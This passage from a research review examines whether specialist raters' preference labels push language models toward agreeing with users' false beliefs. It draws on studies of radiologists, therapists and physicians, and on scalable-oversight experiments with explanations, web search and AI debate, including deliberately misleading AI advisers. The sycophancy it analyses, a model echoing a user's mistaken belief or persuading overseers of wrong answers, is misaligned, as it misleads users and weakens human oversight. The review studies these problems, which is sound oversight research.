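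*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that specialists rely on their own judgement more than they should. The researchers studied how professional radiologists used AI predictions and contextual information that the AI didn't have. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement from AI to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and wrongly treating them as statistically independent of their own information.

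Unlike the studies of referees, this study compares how much weight specialists gave the advice with how much it deserved. It therefore shows that the radiologists relied on their own view more than their knowledge justified. Raters in other fields may not make the same mistake to the same degree, since reading scans is a specialised task and radiologists may have particular views about AI.

Treating the predictions as independent can also make a specialist overconfident when she and an AI system agree. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would be right 94% of the time when they agreed. But both judge the same scan, and a blurred image may mislead both. If they are both wrong on 12% of scans instead of 4%, they are right only 86% of the time when they agree.

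A doctor who labels a language model's answers about medicine has probably learned from many of the same textbooks as the model. When an answer matches what she remembers, she and the model may be repeating the same source, so the match should raise her confidence less than if a colleague had reached that conclusion from separate evidence.

### Relying on a belief and being right

Few of these experiments compare specialists with people who know little about the subject, and those that do have mixed results. Mahoney mentions a logical reasoning test of 30 scientists and 15 Protestant ministers with relatively little education. Both groups looked mainly for confirmation, but the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often. The test measured reasoning rather than knowledge of a field. MacCoun cites an experiment in which caffeine drinkers were less able to dismiss findings about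 its dangers if they already understood research methods. Knowing how to evaluate evidence might therefore weaken belief-matching even if knowing many facts doesn't.

In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman asked participants about their beliefs first, which the misconception experiment did not do. The 94 participants predicted what a study would find before reading the report, and they rated its methods more highly when the result confirmed their prediction. Running the same procedure with specialists and non-specialists on the same material would show directly whether expertise changes the size of the effect.

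Knowing whether experts favour their own beliefs less than others do would not settle whose labels are better, because an expert who relies more on her beliefs may also have fewer wrong ones. In an invented example, a specialist holds the correct belief on 95% of questions before she reads the answers, and sides with her belief 60% of the time when it is wrong. A non-specialist holds the correct belief on 60% of questions, and sides with his belief 30% of the time when it is wrong. Only 3% of the specialist's labels then favour a wrong belief, compared with 12% of the non-specialist's.

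Studies like Mahoney's measure something close to stubbornness, so on their own they would make the specialist look like the worse rater. But how often her labels favour wrong beliefs also depends on her prior accuracy on the questions that produce mixed pairs. At 80% accuracy, her labels favour wrong beliefs as often as the other rater's do, and below 80% they do so more often.

The evidence on whether specialists know when they might be wrong is less encouraging. Mahoney asked his referees to predict how closely they would agree with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. They predicted 0.69 for the methods and 0.72 for the recommendation, but the actual figures were 0.03 and 0.30. Referees who disagree about whether the same methods are good can't all be right, so at least some of them should have been less sure. Such overconfident raters will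 ignore a check that is more reliable than they are, as the earlier calculation showed.

Calibration may depend more on feedback than on years of experience. Unlike a weather forecaster, a referee may never learn whether she was right. An anaesthetist can usually see within minutes whether a dose has worked, but a psychiatrist may wait months to learn whether a treatment is helping. We might expect anaesthetists to give better labels than equally knowledgeable psychiatrists when their beliefs are poorly supported, though none of these experiments tested that.

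Several differences limit how far results about referees and clinicians apply to raters. Mahoney's referees had 45 days, wrote detailed comments and in one case did their own calculations on the invented data. Raters often have a few minutes, but they see both sides of the question at once. The studies give good reason to expect that specialists will favour answers that fit their beliefs and look harder for faults in the others. They don't show how large either effect would be in preference labels, and MacCoun describes such biases as often "subtle and small in magnitude".

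### Errors that a profession shares

Specialists' tendency to favour their own beliefs does the most damage when they all share the same mistaken belief. For example, the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes many stomach ulcers, and painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the rest, but for much of the twentieth century doctors generally blamed stress and excess acid.

Suppose a company had trained a chatbot before this discovery became widely known, and a user wrote that stress must have caused his ulcer. The numbers here are invented. If 95% of gastroenterologists believe the stress explanation, 5% know the truth, and all of them choose the answer that fits their belief 98% of the time, then the answer that agrees with the user wins 93% of comparisons. If half of the general public believes the stress explanation and chooses the answer that fits it 90% of the time, while the rest guess,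 then the answer that agrees with the user wins 70% of comparisons.

Here the experts' labels are worse than everyone else's. In the idealised training described earlier, with β set at 1, a language model that starts by agreeing with the user 30% of the time would end up agreeing 50% of the time if trained on the public's labels and 85% if trained on the gastroenterologists' labels. A majority vote of five gastroenterologists would favour the stress explanation 99.7% of the time.

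The company would have had trouble noticing this, because a test of medical knowledge written by gastroenterologists would have marked the stress explanation as correct. On that test, the raters' prior accuracy would have looked excellent, and their confidence in the explanation would have looked well calibrated.

Disagreement among raters is also weak evidence that they don't share a bias. Mahoney's referees hardly agreed about the methods, yet as a group they still favoured the manuscript that suited their beliefs. Averaging over hundreds of referees would have removed most of the random variation but not the 1.8-point gap. Mahoney suggests that training might make referees agree more, but points out that they could agree perfectly by sharing the same biases.

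Combining specialists' labels can still remove most errors while leaving the shared ones. Suppose five specialists label the same 1,000 mixed pairs. On 20 pairs the whole profession is wrong, and on the other 980 each specialist independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. A single specialist will get about 118 pairs wrong, including the 20 shared errors. A majority vote reduces the total to about 28, but it still includes those 20, so about 70% of the remaining errors are ones that no other specialist would catch.

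Discussion can do better than voting if specialists can recognise the right answer when somebody proposes it. If each of r people finds the right answer with probability p, and one person who finds it is enough to convince the rest, the group succeeds with probability:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^r

If five specialists each have a 30% chance of finding the right answer, a group that adopts it whenever at least one of them finds it will be right 83% of the time, whereas a majority vote would be right only 16% of the time. MacCoun warns that real groups rarely do this well. The person with the right answer usually needs at least some support, and the others need an agreed way to tell that it is right. When group members have only their opinions to go on, the majority tends to gain more influence than its size justifies.

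Recruiting people with different beliefs is more promising, because biases in opposite directions can partly cancel out. For example, a developer could hire both behaviourists and their critics to judge answers about whether rewards undermine children's interest. This is harder when nearly everyone trained in the subject has learned the same thing. MacCoun adds that the history of science gives little reason to assume that any side in a current dispute is right.

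## What specialists' labels reward in medicine, science and other expert fields

Referees and clinicians tend to favour findings that fit their beliefs, but reviewing a manuscript is a different task from comparing a language model's answers. Researchers have collected judgements of such answers from therapists, physicians, lawyers and scientists, apparently without recording what these specialists believed beforehand. No study seems to measure agreement bias in specialists' preference labels directly. The judgements do show how much weight specialists give to correctness compared with style, and how often they agree with one another.

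### When specialists and other people rate the same answers

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, asked 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists to rate answers to mental-health questions. They took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where licensed therapists answer questions, and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Each participant rated both answers to three questions. They rated whether each answer was clear, answered the question, and was supportive and respectful, and how much they liked it overall. Therapists also rated whether it was professionally acceptable. The researchers did not mention that a language model might have written some of the answers.

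The public rated the language models' answers higher on every scale. So did the therapists, even on professional acceptability, although many of their results are no longer significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The therapists' preference may have been just as strong as the public's, since they judged only 69 pairs of answers, against 450 for the public, and a smaller sample gives weaker statistical evidence of the same preference. Their 69 judgements were also spread over 90 questions, which leaves very little overlap for measuring how far the therapists agreed with one another.

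Professional training therefore didn't reverse the public's preference, but none of the scales measured whether an answer was true. Many questions of this kind have no single correct answer, and the therapists could judge the answers only by their own knowledge and experience.

Style may explain much of the preference. The effect sizes that Wang and colleagues report imply that a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer was longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time, and a Gemini answer about 83% of the time. The language models' answers were also more positive in tone and used a more varied vocabulary. They contained more hedging words, so an assertive tone is unlikely to explain the preference. The therapists' answers may also have been unusually weak, since therapists may take less care on a public forum than with their own patients.

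Raters can like an answer without trusting its source. About three-quarters of the public participants said they would rather seek help from a human therapist, and only about a quarter of the therapists would recommend language models even for general information about mental health. In about 45 to 60% of cases, participants correctly identified who had written both answers to a question, compared with 16% expected from guessing. Members of the public who could do this did not rate the answers significantly differently from those who could not.

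The preference also appears outside therapy. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites earlier work in which physicians preferred language models' answers to clinicians' on most scales.

A fairer comparison would remove differences in length. For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), three cancer physicians rated answers that three language models and licensed medical social workers had written to real patients' questions. The researchers prompted the models to write answers about as long as the social workers' and removed phrases that would reveal the source. The physicians also rated each of the 648 paragraphs of medical advice separately, which should make them less likely to overlook a dangerous sentence in an answer that seems good overall. They could mark why a paragraph might be harmful.

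In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to patient-style questions. The laypeople rated everything favourably and hardly distinguished between the models. They tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored those answers higher for accuracy and completeness. With Gemini, they tended to trust the answers that physicians considered more accurate. The groups are too small to tell whether the two models differ in this way. If the ChatGPT pattern is real, training on laypeople's labels could favour simpler answers over more accurate ones, even if no rater preferred an answer because it was wrong.

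### Careful readers without special knowledge

Specialists may give better labels because they know more or because they read more carefully. Two studies help separate these explanations because their "experts" had no special knowledge of the subject matter.

In Nahum, Calderon and colleagues' *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), raters judged whether a short text was consistent with a source text. In one example, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the short text reads, "She is the nominee in 2016." The two are consistent, although the dataset originally labeled them inconsistent. A rater can see this without knowing anything about American politics, because the two texts contain all the evidence needed.

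The experts were two of the researchers, who knew the guidelines well. The other raters were crowdworkers with minimal qualifications, three of whom labelled each example. Nahum and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which compares the observed rate of agreement, p_o, with the rate that chance alone would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed 60.5% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.07 because chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement. The two researchers agreed on 75.7% of their examples, for a kappa of 0.49, even though their task was harder. They mostly judged examples on which language models had disagreed with the original label, and the crowdworkers' kappa on such examples was about zero.

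The researchers then discussed their disagreements, which raised their agreement to 93.2% and their kappa to 0.85. At least one of them must have changed a judgement on about one example in six. The higher agreement partly reflects persuasion, since their judgements were no longer independent after the discussion.

These results suggest that giving someone the evidence isn't enough if they don't read it closely. Crowdworkers who labelled more examples did better, either because they improved with practice or because more careful people stayed longer. Nahum and colleagues deliberately studied crowdworkers with little screening or training, and note that screened and trained ones may do better.

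The datasets' original labels were wrong in 6 to 21% of the examples sampled. The researchers looked for errors only where a group of language models disagreed with the label, so they missed any mistakes that the models also made. Correcting the errors raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%. One smaller model, which the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth place out of nine. It may have learned to repeat the labels' mistakes, as a reward model can learn to repeat those of raters.

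Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how people weigh errors against style. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, with factual errors, with language errors or at half the usual length, and edited the answers by hand where necessary. One answer with major errors recommended relieving stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 "experts" with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The experts were not specialists in the subjects, and Wu and Aji had removed questions that required special knowledge.

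They report the results as Elo ratings, a system that chess organisations use to rank players. If two kinds of answer have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of the first against the second, counting a tie as half a win, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. The ratings imply the following scores for a correct answer of about 100 words:

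| Correct answer compared with an answer that has | Crowdworkers | Educated raters |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Grammatical errors | 61% | 58% |
| No errors but half the length | 67% | 68% |

*Calculated from the ratings in Wu and Aji.*

The two groups penalised short answers about equally, but the educated raters penalised serious factual errors much more. Going by the ratings, a long answer with several major errors would score 58% against a short correct one with crowdworkers, and only 31% with educated raters. Neither group cared much about a single minor error. These were mostly invented names or wrong numbers, which a reader would usually have to look up, whereas common sense is enough to reject Floga.

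The educated raters spent only about two minutes on each comparison, so their advantage didn't come from long investigations. Their figures are rough because they made only 200 comparisons, or about 33 for each kind of answer. The difference on major errors is probably too large to be just noise, but the small differences in the table could be noise.

In a second experiment, Wu and Aji asked for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. The crowdworkers still rated short correct answers (963) almost the same for accuracy as short answers with several major errors (955). Asking people to judge accuracy evidently doesn't help much if they don't look for errors.

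### What subject knowledge adds

For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 specialists in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, computing and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The specialists compared pairs of answers to questions from the discussion site Reddit. In some pairs, people had written both answers, and in others GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had written one. The specialists reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph explaining each choice.

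The researchers compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowdworkers who had judged answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages. The specialists mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness was a deciding factor 12 times for specialists and 6 times for crowdworkers. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness and specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject.

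Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both groups, and equally common in each. Subject knowledge led specialists to give accuracy more weight, but they still cared how an answer read. They were right to, since many of the questions came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The groups judged different questions, and the specialists' explanations were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention accuracy.

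One specialist rejected an answer about blood clots because it implied that blood thinners break clots down, which they don't. She chose based on a belief that was correct, which is how belief-matching should work according to the case for informed raters. A rater who didn't know the difference between preventing a clot and dissolving one would probably have missed the mistake.

Beliefs can also influence judgements of completeness. Another specialist preferred an answer about baldness because it covered hormones and the environment, and complained that both answers left out genetics. A rater can only notice an omission if she already thinks the missing point belongs in the answer. If she is wrong about what matters, she may prefer an answer that repeats her mistake and call it more complete.

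On the website SciArena, researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote on two language models' answers. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses 20,832 votes from the site. The first participants were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers and an hour of training. Both models work from the same retrieved passages and cite them, so voters can check a claim against the paper cited for it. The site also removes bold text and bullet points to keep formatting from influencing votes.

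Zhao and colleagues estimated how several features affected the votes and compared the results with those from similar websites for the general public. They used a language model to judge whether each citation supported the claim attached to it.

| Feature of the answer | Researchers on SciArena | General public on Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the claim | +0.155 | +0.29 |
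| Citations that are irrelevant or contradict the claim | −0.154 | +0.27 |
| Number of citations | +0.039 | +0.209 |
| Length | +0.141 | +0.33 |

*Bradley–Terry coefficients from Zhao and colleagues. A positive figure means that voters favoured answers with more of the feature.*

The public rewarded citations whether or not they supported the claim. Researchers rewarded citations that supported the claim and penalised those that didn't, so they seem to have checked the citations or recognised which papers were relevant. They still preferred longer answers, though apparently less than the public did. The websites differ in their questions, models and formatting as well as their voters, so expertise may account for only part of the difference.

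A supported claim can still be false if the cited paper is wrong. The researchers may also have known little about some of the topics. About a third of the questions were requests to explain a concept and another quarter were about the current state of a field, which suggests that people often used the site to learn. On such questions, the researchers' advantage over the public may come more from knowing how to read papers than from already having accurate beliefs about the answer.

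### Specialists and patients' false assumptions

Most of these studies use ordinary questions, but agreement bias matters most when the prompt contains a false belief. In a small review reported in *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians assessed language models' answers to patients' questions that were based on false assumptions. They found that the models often recognised the false assumption but that the rest of the answer "drowned out" the correction. In three of ten GPT-5 answers that addressed the assumption, the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, when a patient asks how to tell whether a dangerous change of diet is working, a model may warn against the diet and then explain what to monitor.

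The physicians also criticised answers that accepted a diagnosis the patient had assumed. If a patient asks about lymphoma, a doctor would first ask about other symptoms, but the model may discuss lymphoma without doing so.

Specialists can therefore recognise quite subtle agreement with a user's false belief, and they consider it a fault. This gives some support to the case for informed raters, but the physicians had reason to look for false assumptions because the review focused on how models handle them. A physician choosing the more helpful of two long answers might pay less attention to a missing warning. The review also shows that an answer can correct a belief in one sentence and go along with it in the next ten. Two such answers wouldn't form a clean mixed pair, and a label would show which one the physician preferred but not how much the quality of the correction influenced her.

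Physicians also sometimes accept a language model's errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians made decisions on dermatological questions with help from a language model that cited up to five source passages per answer. The invitations did not disclose that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The model's help made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. The model was right on about 86% of the eligible questions, so trusting it was usually sensible.

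General trust in the model, like general distrust of AI, should have little effect on a rater's choice between two contradictory answers. Trust could still matter if she has no firm belief and one answer cites more sources, or if both answers share an error and she assumes they can't both be wrong.

### How far specialists agree with one another

If specialists' labels mostly reflected the truth, specialists in the same field should usually agree. Their actual agreement varies a good deal:

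| Judgement | Raters | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers about scientific literature is better | Researchers with similar backgrounds (Zhao and colleagues) | 82% | 0.76 |
| Which of two answers to a Reddit question is better | Specialists in the same field (Xu and colleagues) | not given | 0.40 to 0.65 |
| Whether a medical answer meets a stated criterion | Physicians (Borgohain and Mariathas) | about 78% | about 0.37 |

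*The last kappa is a rough calculation from the physicians' overall rates of approval and disagreement.*

Similar rates of agreement can give very different kappas because the rates expected by chance differ. The physicians judged a criterion met 77% of the time, so two of them judging at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases. The researchers had four options, including a tie and "both bad", and would agree by chance about 40% of the time.

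The physicians' judgements come from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025 to test language models. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether each answer met a given criterion. At least one physician dissented in 22.5% of cases. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so removing a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 82% depended on the particular case.

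Missing information was one of the few factors that clearly increased disagreement. A separate panel of physicians had classified some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The judges disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the prompt was vague or left out relevant facts, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the only uncertainty came from medicine itself. Perhaps physicians agree that an answer to an open medical question should say that it is open. But if a patient asks which painkiller to take and doesn't mention whether she is pregnant, each physician has to assume something about her, and their assumptions may differ.

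These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also found no sign that judging within one's own specialty affected disagreement. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

Zhao and colleagues also asked researchers to judge the same pairs again at least two weeks later. The researchers agreed with their own first judgement 94% of the time, but with another specialist only 82% of the time. The gap was widest in the humanities and social sciences, where the figures were 96% and 78%. Much of the disagreement between researchers therefore seems to come from stable differences in what they know or value. Asking several people, rather than the same person twice, would reveal these differences.

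Specialists in other fields sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite work in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding between normal tissue and cancer, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. A pathologist choosing between two answers about such a biopsy might therefore choose differently on another day.

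Even when specialists mostly agree about quality, they may disagree about which of two similar answers is better. In *LEXam* (2025), a collection of law exam questions, three legal experts scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70 but differed by about two points on average. Some of that difference could come from one expert being stricter than another, which wouldn't affect how either ranks two answers. The rest could lead experts to rank answers of similar quality differently.

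Specialists already supply labels for training. About 12% of the 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public preference dataset, come from specialists in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and about 22% from specialists in programming. Raters could also record how strong their preference was. Strong preferences were common in both specialist sections and in the general section, while hedged ones were more common in the multilingual section. The researchers suspect this is because a different company supplied the multilingual section's raters. If so, the recorded strength of a preference may depend more on how a company trains its raters than on how sure they are, which would make it a poor substitute for a measure of calibration.

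### When specialists get the answer wrong

Checking whether specialists' labels are right, and not just consistent, requires a reliable answer key. In the hardest fields, specialists have trouble writing one. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

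This figure describes problems and their answers, not preference labels. Mistakes in an answer key have nothing to do with style or tact, and an error in a problem doesn't always make its stated answer wrong. Still, the figure suggests a limit on how reliable specialists' labels can be. If experts make so many errors in problems they wrote themselves, a mathematician with half an hour to compare two unfamiliar proofs is unlikely to be much more reliable. The limit is probably far less severe for everyday medical or legal questions, where many specialists know the answer and have good sources for it.

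Errors in a key also make it harder to judge the raters. If a specialist picks the right answer from 95% of pairs and the key is wrong about 10% of them, she will match the key only 86% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. A developer may then conclude that she is less accurate than she is. If she shares the mistaken beliefs of whoever wrote the key, she will look more accurate than she is, like the gastroenterologists who blamed stress for ulcers.

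Comparing a specialist's choices with her own detailed scores requires no answer key. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers scored legal documents against a list of criteria drawn up by experts, and also compared the same documents in pairs and chose the better one. A language model had written the documents to be excellent, good or intermediate in quality. The lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, and they produced 1,539 scores and 1,530 choices across 30 tasks. When a lawyer's choice contradicts her own scores, something other than the listed criteria must have influenced it, such as style, a belief or a consideration that the list left out.

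*LegalRewardBench* (2026) describes a way to combine imperfect sources into more reliable labels. Legal annotators first write criteria based on a reference answer. A fixed rule or a language model then scores the answers, and the researchers select pairs whose scores differ clearly. An annotator checks each pair against the criteria, and the researchers keep only the pairs where the annotator agrees with the automatic preference.

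If the automatic preference were right 90% of the time and the annotator 85% of the time, with independent errors, this would keep 78% of the pairs, and about 98% of those would be labeled correctly. In practice the errors won't be independent, because the annotator uses the same criteria that guided the scoring.

The procedure also discards the pairs that would be most informative about agreement bias. If an annotator prefers the answer that fits her mistaken belief and the automatic score is higher for the other answer, the pair is removed. If the reference answer contains the same mistake, the pair stays in the dataset with the wrong label.

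## Whether giving raters the means to check reduces the bias

Specialists often know more than other people, read more carefully and have better sources, so comparing the two groups can't show how much checking matters on its own. A cleaner test takes people with similar knowledge and varies the help they get. Researchers have done this with encyclopaedia passages, written explanations, web searches and debates. (The misconception experiment has no such comparison, because Sharma and colleagues told all their crowdworkers not to look anything up.)

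Participants in these experiments usually decided whether a claim was true or which of two short answers was right. They didn't supply preference labels, but a rater has to make the same judgement to label a mixed pair accurately. Tact and style may also affect the rater's choice.

### Sources and explanations

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims using Wikipedia, with the aim of fooling readers. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons.

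Some participants saw only the claims. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true, or both. A final group read two explanations by ChatGPT, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false. When ChatGPT gave a single explanation, it judged the claim correctly 78% of the time.

| What participants saw | Accuracy on all claims | When ChatGPT's single verdict was right | When it was wrong |
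|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Two opposing explanations | about 69% | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and ChatGPT's explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |

*Results from Si and colleagues. Figures marked "about" are weighted averages of the two columns to their right.*

Passages and explanations raised average accuracy by about the same amount, and participants needed one minute per claim with an explanation, compared with two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, participants who read its explanation did worse than those who had no help.

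The earlier test for bias also applies here, with ChatGPT's verdict in place of the user's belief. Participants who read the explanation agreed with ChatGPT 87% of the time when it was right and 65% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 22 points. Those who read only the passages never saw the verdict, but their answers matched it 79% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong, a gap of 33 points. With the claim alone, the gap was 10 points. Both helped people tell true claims from false ones, but passages helped more, and explanations also made people agree with ChatGPT more in general. If ChatGPT had been right on only half of the claims and participants had responded the same way, they would have scored about 61% with explanations and 67% with passages.

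Adding the passages to the explanation didn't clearly undo the explanation's influence. Participants who saw both spent as long on each claim as those who saw only the passages, so they seem to have read the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw only the passages. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be chance.

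Even on their own, the passages helped little on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. ChatGPT had written its explanations from the same passages, which lacked some of the necessary evidence for nearly a fifth of the claims. Both ChatGPT and the participants were less accurate on those claims. If a check relies on the same sources as the language model, it can therefore be weakest where the model is most likely to make a mistake.

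Reading two opposing explanations is the closest of these tasks to labelling a mixed pair. It raised accuracy by about 10 points over reading the claim alone, and reading the passages did not raise it significantly more. A mixed pair may therefore already give a rater some of the help that a source would. However, in about 27% of the cases that Si and colleagues analysed, participants noticed that both explanations supported the same answer, which can't happen in a mixed pair. In another 42%, they chose whichever side seemed more convincing. No group saw opposing explanations together with passages, so the experiment doesn't show how much a source would help a rater who can already see both answers.

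*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar difference between right and wrong help in its experiments. Showing people a model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Splitting the question into smaller tasks, without showing the model's answers, did not produce the same imbalance.

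*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that AI predictions raised people's accuracy on a reasoning task from 25% to between 53% and 61%. When a language model explained the predictions, participants accepted 84% of the right ones but recovered from only 16% of the wrong ones. When they saw the predicted probabilities instead, they accepted 76% and recovered from 38%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of help.

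### Searching after seeing an answer

A person who can question a language model might do better than one who only reads its explanation. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable model while answering specialist exam questions or questions about a long story they had only five minutes to read. With the model's help, participants scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

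The experiment had only five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best unaided performer from each group, because they wanted to study people who lacked the relevant knowledge. On the exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the others.

The remaining participants' knowledge may still explain much of the gain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows 40% of the answers for certain and copies a model that is right on 75% of the others. She will score 85%, ten points more than the model, without checking anything it tells her. (Longer conversations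 may also simply be a sign of harder questions.)

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment that left less room for this strategy. They asked 192 people about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants' accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71% after they questioned a language model that was right 75% of the time. Each participant received one question that the model had got wrong when asked directly, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 40 of these cases, the participant had noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from several of them. In another 20, the model had switched to the right answer.

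Half of the participants first read arguments for both possible answers. They were less inclined to adopt the model's answer and did better on the questions the model had got wrong, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

In a second experiment, 106 freelancers had a more realistic chance to check GPT-4's answers. They each worked through 48 questions, gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and the participants knew it made mistakes.

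Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. This still happened in the later group, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, in which people who expect an answer to be right count any support for part of it as support for the whole. If so, people's expectations about an answer affect the result of their check.

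Participants finished with 74% accuracy. A separate group of ten people, who searched without seeing GPT-4's answer, averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. However, ten people are too few to be sure, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random.

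A rater comparing two answers is in a somewhat better position because she doesn't know in advance that one of them is probably right. But her own belief, or the one stated in the prompt, could play the same role as GPT-4's answer if she looks for evidence to support it.

### Hearing both sides

Debate gives a person arguments for each answer and lets each side point out the other's mistakes. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by asking judges difficult questions about science-fiction stories the judges had not read. Two people who had the story argued for different answers and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The comparison sessions used a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time.

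Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. Because the stories were fictional, the judges could hardly know the answers beforehand. Before 91% of the debates, they gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. This makes the result unusually clear evidence that people without prior knowledge can judge better when they have something to check. It doesn't show what happens when a judge starts with a false belief.

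The judges' mistakes had different causes in the two settings. In just over half of the errors with a single adviser, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the errors in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. Judges also ended some debates before the other side could respond to the argument that had persuaded them.

Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and a single adviser when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers. Khan and colleagues (2024) later tested language models of different strengths. Recchia and colleagues report that judges in that study agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result, because the advisers still argued for the wrong answer half the time.

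Much of the benefit of debate may come from the evidence it reveals. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point out that in earlier work, debate helped when the debaters had a source text the judge couldn't see. Without such a text, debate did not consistently do better than letting judges answer directly.

### Judges who start out wrong

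Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, come closest to testing whether help can overcome a false belief. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. They gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser over three rounds, and answered again. The debaters and advisers had relevant sources and could cite them.

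Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, who again argued for the truth half the time, accuracy fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges who saw a debate were 15 points more accurate afterwards than those who had an adviser, but for sceptics the difference was about 5 points and not statistically significant. Mainstream judges and sceptics started with similar accuracy, so a mainstream outlook gave people little advantage on these questions.

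The results look different when we separate judges by whether their first answer was right:

| Help | Right afterwards, if the first answer was right | Right afterwards, if the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the truth | 90% | 75% |
| One adviser arguing for the falsehood | 49% | 19% |
| Debate | 85% | 45% |

*The debate figures are calculations from the accuracy and the share of changed answers that Rahman and colleagues report.*

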